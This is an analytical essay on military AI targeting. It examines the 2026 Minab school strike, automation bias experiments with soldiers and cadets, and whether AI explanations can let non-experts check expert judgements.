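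A doctor can usually look at the patient's whole record, but an officer may be allowed to read that "a reliable source" reported launchers in the area without being allowed to read the report or learn who the source was. Intelligence agencies have good reason to withhold these details, since a leak can get an informant killed, but the officer may then mistake two warnings from the same informant for independent confirmation. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, Cohen quotes officials who say that the Pentagon and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, have used classification to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share.

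An officer also doesn't reliably find out whether the system's label was right. A destroyed truck may leave too little wreckage to show whether its rail was part of a launcher or a crane. If the officer rejects the label and nobody attacks, the truck drives away, and the officer learns of a mistake only if someone later reports that the truck was a launcher. An operator who approves every recommendation and rarely hears of a mistake may therefore wrongly conclude that the system makes few.

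The US military has a procedure for learning from strikes, called battle damage assessment. As Cohen describes it, the first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In a third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. Only this last stage is broad enough to reveal a fault in the reasoning for choosing a target, but the analysts who do it are scarce and are also needed to work on the next day's targets.

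### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in The Straits Times in October, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

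Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that Iran does not possess. In March the New York Times reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

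The Pentagon has not published its findings, and news organisations had reported no release by the end of November. Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers told Cohen that an outside general had submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, officials told the Straits Times that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

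Claims about AI's role in the Minab school strike rest on anonymous accounts of an unpublished investigation. The most detailed come from Bloomberg, as relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. According to that article, investigators listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the civilian-protection teams. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that used to take hours reportedly took minutes, and no civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Many other outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, but this does not corroborate it.

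CNN's sources told Cohen that databases had contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, from the same CNN reporting, that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had also recorded some of the changes in 2019, in a system not connected to that database.

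Both accounts may be true, although it would be odd for staff to count on software to flag old data while commanders ignored its warnings. The staff who used Maven and the commanders who approved the targets were not necessarily looking at the same screens. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. If most targets on the list carried one, a warning could not show which target had become a school, and heeding them all would have meant postponing much of the attack.

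AI's role in the strike remains unclear. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Maven may have proposed the site, raised its priority, or only passed on a target that had been in the database for years. Nobody has said publicly whether a language model summarised anything about the site, or whether the person who approved the strike saw a reason for the recommendation, a warning or a recent picture. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that such systems had largely worked as programmed in the war, and that people may have been unable to keep up with them.

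The same kind of mistake can happen without modern AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US planners had taken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved three years earlier, and the databases meant to prevent strikes on it still listed its old address. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one, but the strike went ahead.

Checking the Minab target would have taken less expertise than checking the truck, because most people can recognise a playground, whereas recognising a launch rail takes training. An explanation such as "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" could have been faithful but unsound. Showing the date of the listing beside a recent picture of the site would have been more useful, even to a non-expert.

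Operators may have had time to check a recent picture of each target. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At one minute per target, 20 people could have checked 1,000 pictures in 50 minutes. A full review, at one hour of work per target, would have taken the same 20 people 50 hours without a break, or 2,000 people half an hour. A quick look would miss a school in a plain building with no playground, so it can't replace a full review, but it might have been enough to identify the school at Minab.

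After the strike, according to Zee News, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Such flags could help non-experts a great deal, because a claim like "this site has a playground" is easy to confirm. Whether they make strikes safer depends on whether staff still check the records carefully. Suppose that five of 100 target records are wrong, that staff would catch four of them by hand, and that the software catches three. If the software replaces the staff, two errors remain instead of one. If both check every record and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of remaining errors falls to 5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4. But staff who expect the software to find the problems, as some at Central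 Command reportedly did, are likely to check less carefully.

### What the rules ask operators to understand

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence at Minab violated the duty to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times reports in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* that a UN-backed fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House rejected the mission's report. The duty to verify applies whatever software an army uses, but people can disagree about how much checking is feasible when a commander has little time.

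The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. Training must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. However, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that helps staff compile a list of targets for an ordinary missile can fall outside it, even though a mistake in the list can be just as deadly.

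The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and dozens of other countries have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

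Both documents mainly call for knowledge of the system. An officer could complete the training, know that Maven does badly in snow, and still be unable to identify the object on the truck. That knowledge helps the officer recognize when to call an analyst, but it is less useful if the analyst has left.

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 pushes the other way. It tells the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. Operators would then have little time to learn where one model fails before the next arrives. (Some writers argue that military AI doesn't need to explain itself as long as it has passed good enough tests, but frequent replacement makes testing harder too.)

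CSET's researchers want adoption to continue, with more support for users. In 2025, Probasco, Helen Toner and others recommended clear limits on what each system is for and thorough training for its operators, and warned about biased data and automation bias. In the 2026 study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that more sophisticated AI tools are making military data easier to understand even as its volume grows. That is plausible for finding and combining information, but the problem at Minab was a record that was easy to understand and wrong.

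Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Under the reported practice with Lavender, for example, an officer who checks only the target's sex before approving a name has still met a requirement for human approval.

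Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend using new systems in command centres during real operations, so that staff gain experience and can tell software engineers what goes wrong. For this to work, the people who use and build the systems need to hear about mistakes. After Minab, Cohen's sources said, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing those involved in the strike, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for its usual full review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

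## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and intelligence staff

Real operations rarely show how often operators accept wrong recommendations. Experimenters know the right answers in advance, so they can include wrong recommendations and count how many people follow them. Few have done this with military personnel, and the largest such study seems to have measured how willing people are to follow a machine rather than whether they notice its errors.

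Both overreliance and underreliance on automated systems can cause deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute these accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation put more weight on crew members misreporting the system's data under stress, so the case is not a clear example of algorithm aversion.

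### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to know whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts, according to their description of the project in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

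*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

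The study's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog (Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*), calls the added detail "explainable AI" features. According to a reader's comment under the post, which is weak evidence, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. For the truck, these might be a photograph, an intercepted call and a report of launchers nearby. Users can't tell from source data alone how the system combined the three items or what it ignored.

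Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any recommendation that participants could have recognised as wrong. Both compare approval of strikes, so they don't show whether anyone caught an error. The X-ray experiment didn't show this either, because all its advice was right. The gap in approval would disappear even if added detail made participants approve more of the system's recommendations, both right and wrong. The abstract also says that the added features led to more thoughtful evaluations, but an officer can think carefully about three pieces of evidence and still not know that a fourth contradicts them.

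People who prefer human officers may be well informed, since image analysts have outperformed Maven in the Pentagon's own tests. Their preference is not necessarily algorithm aversion in the sense of rejecting advice that they should follow. The finding of no automation bias means that participants did not favour the machine over people, but they may still have trusted both too much.

Even the larger gap for strikes with high collateral damage could reflect a consistent rule, which is that an officer should be more certain before approving a strike when a wrong approval would do more harm. Suppose an officer believes that a human's recommendations are right 90% of the time and the system's 80%. If a wrong approval is twice as harmful as a wrong rejection, the officer needs to be at least 67% certain and approves strikes recommended by either. If it is six times as harmful, the officer needs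 to be at least 86% certain and approves only those recommended by the human. A small difference in perceived accuracy can therefore produce a large difference in approvals when the stakes are high, even if officers have no particular dislike of machines.

The results seem to conflict with the accounts of officers who approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether participants had behaved differently because researchers were observing them. An officer with a long queue of names, whose commanders have already approved wide use of the list, may also decide differently from someone considering a few scenarios in a survey. Kahn and colleagues attribute errors to the organisation, rather than to the individual operator's bias, when procedures instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

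Approval rates also depend on how people feel about attacking in general. According to the first reader's comment, participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and conservatives. When an experiment only counts approvals, it is hard to separate participants' willingness to attack from their willingness to believe the intelligence.

### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

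Kahn and colleagues did include wrong advice. In May 2025 they asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

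Participants could identify each aircraft by three features: the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first did five practice cases with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten cases, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and the aircraft was partly hidden. Five of these cases were easier, with enough of each feature visible to find the right answer, and five were harder, with one feature completely hidden.

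After a participant's first answer, the survey usually displayed advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the participant could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. It came with a statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, but the survey never gave reasons for the adviser's identification.

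| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Classified as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials with right advice, where this mistake was impossible. About half of the public's 1,592 trials, or 796, should have had wrong advice, and the public followed it in 143 of them, or 18%. The cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 trials, or 8%. These estimates agree closely with the adjusted rates, which come from a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice.

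The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. For the public, this would be 702 people × 5 trials × 45%, or about 1,580. If the advice was correct in half of those trials, 718 cases of aversion would mean people rejected about 90% of the correct advice.

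A more likely explanation is that most of these people had the right answer already, saw that the AI agreed, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so agreement from the start would count as rejection. The nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore say little about whether cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. (The paper acknowledges that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in it.)

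The adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% are still lower than the chance that wrong advice would change a right answer, because they include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. If first answers in these trials were as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 0.083 / 0.77 = 11% of cases when the AI contradicted it, and members of the public in about 0.182 / 0.52 = 35%. These estimates are rough, because participants had unlimited time and a clear view during practice, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than in the headline figures.

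The paper doesn't give a usable figure for how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice. Cadets changed their answers less often than the public under every kind of advice, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to change. Overall, the public changed 23% of their answers and the cadets 14% according to one table, but 11.6% and 6.5% according to the text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

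Unlike the Israeli personnel, the cadets did not measurably prefer advice from people. They switched in 6.5% of cases with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, according to the paper's text. The cadets answered survey questions about aircraft, and a wrong answer harmed nobody in the scenario, whereas the Israeli participants had to consider civilians who would die in the strike. The higher stakes could explain the different results, but so could the participants' nationality, the task or the way the researchers described the AI.

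### Skill, knowledge of AI or military training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. With only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, so the public's score of 52% was hardly better than chance.

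The AI's advice was also right only half the time. If a participant is right with probability p and disagrees with advice that is no better than a coin toss, the participant is right in this share of disagreements:

0.5p / [0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)] = p

If cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, they would therefore have been right in 77% of disagreements, so they had good reason to keep their answers. Members of the public would have been right in 52%, so switching would have made little difference to their accuracy. They didn't know how accurate the advice was, and a person who is guessing can sensibly defer to an adviser described as well trained.

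The public's low score is odd, because the practice had no time limit and people could see everything they needed. Some participants may not have understood the task or tried very hard. Careless answers can look like automation bias, because someone who tosses a coin for both the first and the final answer will switch from right to wrong in a quarter of trials. When the AI's advice is wrong, that switch counts as following it.

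Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores to try to account for skill. They also adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. After these adjustments, the odds that a cadet would switch to wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a member of the public (95% confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). Practice scores made no significant difference in this model.

However, five practice cases are a poor measure of one person's skill. If everyone in the public group had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would still have been about 22 percentage points. It was actually 25 points, so most of the variation was probably luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of a real difference in skill, and the rest can appear in the model as an effect of being at West Point. In the full nine-country sample, where chance errors matter less, people who got every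 practice case wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every case right.

The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft hasn't become any easier and that the average person still knows little about AI. Even if skill at the task hasn't changed, attitudes toward AI may have, because by 2025 many students had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed, and part of this difference could have arisen between 2022 and 2025.

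West Point also selects its students carefully, so the cadets may have been more attentive than the comparison group before they had any military training. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help to separate the effects of selection and training, as would surveying students at selective civilian universities in the same year.

Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets with paying attention to the statement about testing. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public group switched about equally often in both conditions. In the full nine-country sample, the statement mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

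The "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so in this experiment the description was worthless as a sign of quality. It made the cadets who relied on it more readier to accept the adviser's recommendations in general, but couldn't help them work out which ones were wrong. Relying more on a tested system is still sensible, and knowing that a system has been tested takes no expertise in aircraft.

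### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn designed the nine-country survey to find out how knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

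The survey covered 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person received a score from 0 to 1 for AI background, based on two quiz questions, their familiarity with AI, and their experience of programming and using AI applications. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

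The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. In the statistical model, a score of b changes the log odds of switching by

1.289b − 1.547b²

This is highest when b = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42. Starting from 20%, the formula gives 25% at the peak and 16% at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, it gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. Few people scored close to 0.86, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

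The formula also makes it doubtful that knowledge of AI explains the cadets' results. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along the curve, closer to the point where people rely on AI appropriately. With the original weights, the cadets scored about 0.39 on average and the comparison group 0.25, but the formula predicts that both groups would switch about 24% or 25% of the time, the cadets slightly more often. In the raw averages, the peak comes earlier, near a score of 0.2, which fits the argument better, but the peak's location remains uncertain.

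More importantly, Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer after advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their switching rate does not measure automation bias. A person who corrects a mistake after good advice raises the rate as much as one who abandons a right answer. The curve therefore shows that people with a little knowledge of AI were more easily swayed by its advice, but it does not show that they were worse at recognising its errors.

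The appendix contains more useful evidence. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly at identifying aircraft during practice, and checked whether each switch corrected a mistake or introduced one. Only about half of the switches were corrections among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Within this group, people who knew more about AI seemed to make better use of its advice.

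This is one of the few signs that general knowledge of AI could help someone who lacks domain expertise. But the cause may also be that people who know more about AI are more attentive or better at visual puzzles, and five practice cases would not reliably identify who was good at the task. It is also unclear how knowledge of AI would have helped, since the advice gave no reasons and was wrong at random. Someone who knows how neural networks learn still can't tell from the words "enemy airplane" whether the answer is a mistake.

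### Experiments that added explanations

In a 2003 study, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed university students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made participants trust and rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

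Although this explanation described the system's weaknesses, it seems to have made the errors look excusable rather than made people more careful. It also offered little help with the next slide, because viewers who know why an aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a soldier can't tell from that whether it has done so now.

In the Israeli experiments more than 20 years later, added detail likewise increased acceptance of the system relative to human officers. The explanations were of different kinds, and greater acceptance can be an improvement if it was low to begin with. But neither result shows that people became better at finding errors.

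*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) comes closest to testing explanations for intelligence work. Stephen Hood, of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran two sets of experiments during a fellowship at National Intelligence University. One set examined how self-assessed experts and non-experts responded to different displays of an AI's recommendations. The other varied the level of explanation and whether participants could choose it.

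Self-assessed non-experts accepted significantly more recommendations when the AI presented them differently each time. Their answers to a survey afterwards suggested that they had consciously decided to rely on it. People who can't assess either the subject or the display may find it easiest to defer to the AI. If this result holds in military work, frequently replacing models and screens could increase reliance among the staff least able to check the output. The Pentagon's plan to introduce new commercial models within 30 days would make such changes common.

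Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained more. They also reported relying more on its advice, but their decisions showed no such increase. This is promising because explanations should ideally lead people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. When there are only two possible answers, people who become more accurate while accepting the same amount of advice must be doing this, unless their unaided answers have improved.

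However, Hood's key findings don't include separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Hood detected no increase in reliance, but that doesn't prove reliance stayed the same. In the experiment on choice, professionals became more accurate and disliked the AI less when they could choose the level of explanation. Their accuracy improved whichever level they chose, which suggests that the content of the explanations may not have been what helped. Having a choice may have made them pay more attention to the task.

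The finding also concerns people with experience. Hood's comparison of experts and non-experts relies on participants' self-assessments, and self-assessment was a poor guide to ability among the crowdworkers who assessed news articles.

### What senior officers say they trust

The people who approve targets or advise on strategy are usually older and more senior than cadets. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, which described imaginary systems and varied several of their features at once to estimate how much each one matters.

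Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Differences between ranks were limited. Lushenko concludes that these findings contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

The survey shows that senior officers think about a system's features and don't trust every AI equally. But it can't show how they would respond to a particular recommendation, because it gave them none to accept or reject. Lushenko acknowledges that trust in AI may sometimes amount to overreliance, and that people may adopt a technology because leaders and colleagues expect them to.

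The survey also presented the system's precision to the officers as known. In practice, a commander depends on testers to measure it and on analysts to notice when it changes.

### No experiment combined all three conditions

An experiment can show whether explanations help non-experts catch an AI system's errors in military work only if it varies the explanation, compares people with different levels of domain expertise, and reports their responses to right advice separately from their responses to wrong advice.

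| | Participants | Explanation varied | Domain expertise compared | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Yes, with more detailed information | No comparison reported | None reported |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets and the public | No | Only through practice scores | About half |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | No | Only through practice scores | About half |
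| Dzindolet and colleagues | University students | Yes, with reasons why the aid might err | No | Some |
| Hood | Self-assessed experts and non-experts, experienced professionals | Yes | Self-assessed, in a separate set of experiments | Not reported separately in the key findings |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | No | No | No advice given |

None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The cadet experiment has the clearest evidence on wrong advice, but its participants were not trained image analysts and saw no explanations. The Israeli experiments used the most realistic system and varied what participants could see, but the reported results concern approval.

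A suitable experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose that officers without training in aerial images accept 50% of wrong labels, and an explanation reduces this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong labels in each group. If each officer saw ten wrong labels among a larger number of right ones, each group would need about 40 officers, or perhaps 80, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Adding two groups of 80 trained image analysts would bring the total to about 320 people. Recruiting the analysts would probably be the hardest part.

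## Whether explanations can replace expertise

Image analysts are scarce outside experiments too, so it would be very useful if an officer with a good explanation could do an analyst's checking. The best argument that this is possible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it.
2. An explanation supplies the steps to check.
3. A non-expert can check those steps.
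4. So a non-expert with an explanation can do an expert's checking.

### Which tasks the argument fits

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a broken air-conditioning system. Most people can't say which repair it needs, but anyone can tell afterwards whether it works. However, this check doesn't require an explanation of the repair, and it comes too late for someone deciding whether to attack a truck. Some answers are also no easier to check than to find. Confirming that a building contains no civilians means searching every room, which is also how someone would find the answer.

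An explanation doesn't always supply all the steps. A highlighted route through a maze does, but a heat map of a truck marks a place on the roof without showing why a shape there should mean "launcher". A written explanation can leave out the one report that contradicts it. The operator then has to trust the system for the missing steps.

Whether a non-expert can check the steps in an explanation depends on what kind of claims they are. Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can too.

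| Claim | Easier to check than to work out? | Can an explanation supply the steps? | Can a non-expert check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This maze has a way through | Yes | Yes, with a highlighted route | Yes |
| A report places launchers nearby on Tuesday | Yes | Yes, with a link to the report | Yes |
| This site has a playground | Yes | Yes, with a recent picture | Yes |
| This is the right answer to a law-school logic question | Hardly | Yes, with written reasons | Often, but with about as much work as answering it |
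| This bird is a Tennessee warbler | Yes, for a birdwatcher | Yes, with a description of the plumage | Only whether the photograph fits the description, not whether the description fits the species |
| This truck is a launcher | Yes, for an image analyst | Partly, with a highlighted rail and written reasons | Only that there is a long metal object on the roof |

The argument works for the maze, the report and the playground, but these cases don't take expertise. Nobody needs special training to recognise a playground, for example, so the explanation saves the operator a search but doesn't replace expertise. The argument fails for the bird and the truck, which do take expertise, because a non-expert can't check the steps.

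Mathematics is a partial exception, because it has formal rules for checking proofs and nobody has written comparable rules for recognising launchers. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language, so people who can't follow the proof can still learn that it is valid. But they have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that mathematicians and programmers got the rules right.

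Developers could try to put the missing knowledge into the explanation, for example by adding that a launch rail has clamps along its length while a crane has a hinge. This might help with a clear image, but in a blurred one the operator would still have to decide whether a dark line is a clamp or a shadow. The operator would also have to know whether the rule about clamps is true. If image analysts wrote the rule, the operator can reasonably trust it, but the expertise then comes from the analysts. If the system generated it, the operator is using the system's own output to check the system.

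### How a novice can judge an expert

A non-expert who can't check the answer may still be able to judge the adviser. Plato asked whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is less pessimistic, and describes five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

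Most claims in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a novice can rarely judge the argument directly. But the novice can watch experts argue with each other, and if one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. A single explanation from an AI system comes with no opposing argument, which is one reason for the experiments with debate. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching rather than knowledge. A language model answers almost everything quickly and smoothly, so its fluency is an even poorer sign of knowledge.

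Agreement among experts is less reassuring than it seems. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so asking a thousand of them is no better than asking the guru. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second opinion counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If two systems both label the truck a launcher, then

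odds after both labels = odds before × a × b

a = chance that the first system says "launcher" if it is one ÷ chance that it says so if it isn't

b = chance that the second system agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that it agrees if the first is wrong

Suppose one truck in five is a launcher, and each system labels 80% of launchers and 20% of other trucks "launcher". The first system's "launcher" label raises the probability that a truck is a launcher from 20% to 50%. If the systems make their mistakes independently, b is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a second "launcher" label raises the probability to 80%. If the second system agrees with 90% of the first one's correct "launcher" labels and 60% of its false ones, b is only 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%. If the second system always gives the same label as the first, the probability stays at 50%.

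Systems that learned from similar data may well make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An operator who sees two systems give the same label can't tell how independent the systems are, although testers could measure this and tell the operator.

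Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion might count if the copier chose carefully whom to copy. For example, a developer may train a new model on an older one's answers because the older one did well in tests. But that choice is evidence of the older model's general accuracy, and gives the operator no new information about this truck.

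Degrees and licences show a novice that other experts have assessed someone. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are test results and official approval. These are useful if the testers were independent and the tests resembled the job, but it may take some expertise to tell whether the tests did. Test results and approvals also go out of date faster than a person's training, because a single update can change how a system behaves.

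Interests are easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The developer of an AI system earns a fee for it and often supplies both the accuracy figures and the explanations. An operator who knows this can treat the figures with caution.

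Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Novices can check some past answers, even if they couldn't judge them when they were given, because an esoteric claim, which only experts can judge, can become exoteric, meaning that novices can judge it too. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

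An operator could judge a system in the same way if they later learned what each truck was, but in war they often don't. They would also need many cases. Even after 20 right labels in a row, the system's error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and it would take about 300 right labels in a row to rule out an error rate above 1%. Testers can check that many labels by using images whose contents they already know, so the operator has to rely on the testers.

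Goldman's novice has to decide which expert to believe, whereas the operator usually has one system and has to decide which of its labels to believe. A system's credentials, interests and track record are the same for every label it produces, so they can help the operator decide how readily to accept its advice (the bias c) but can't improve discrimination between right and wrong labels. Only the arguments and the agreement between systems vary from truck to truck.

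### Whether explanations teach

Goldman assumes the novice has no time to become an expert. An operator who reads explanations for months might learn what launchers look like, and would then need the explanations less.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied whether people learn from an AI's explanations and what happens when those explanations are wrong. They asked 160 people in the US to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without AI help, then six more alone. The AI always named the right style. One group also received correct explanations, and another received incorrect ones, which might attribute Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building.

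| | Right answers on the twelve buildings | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

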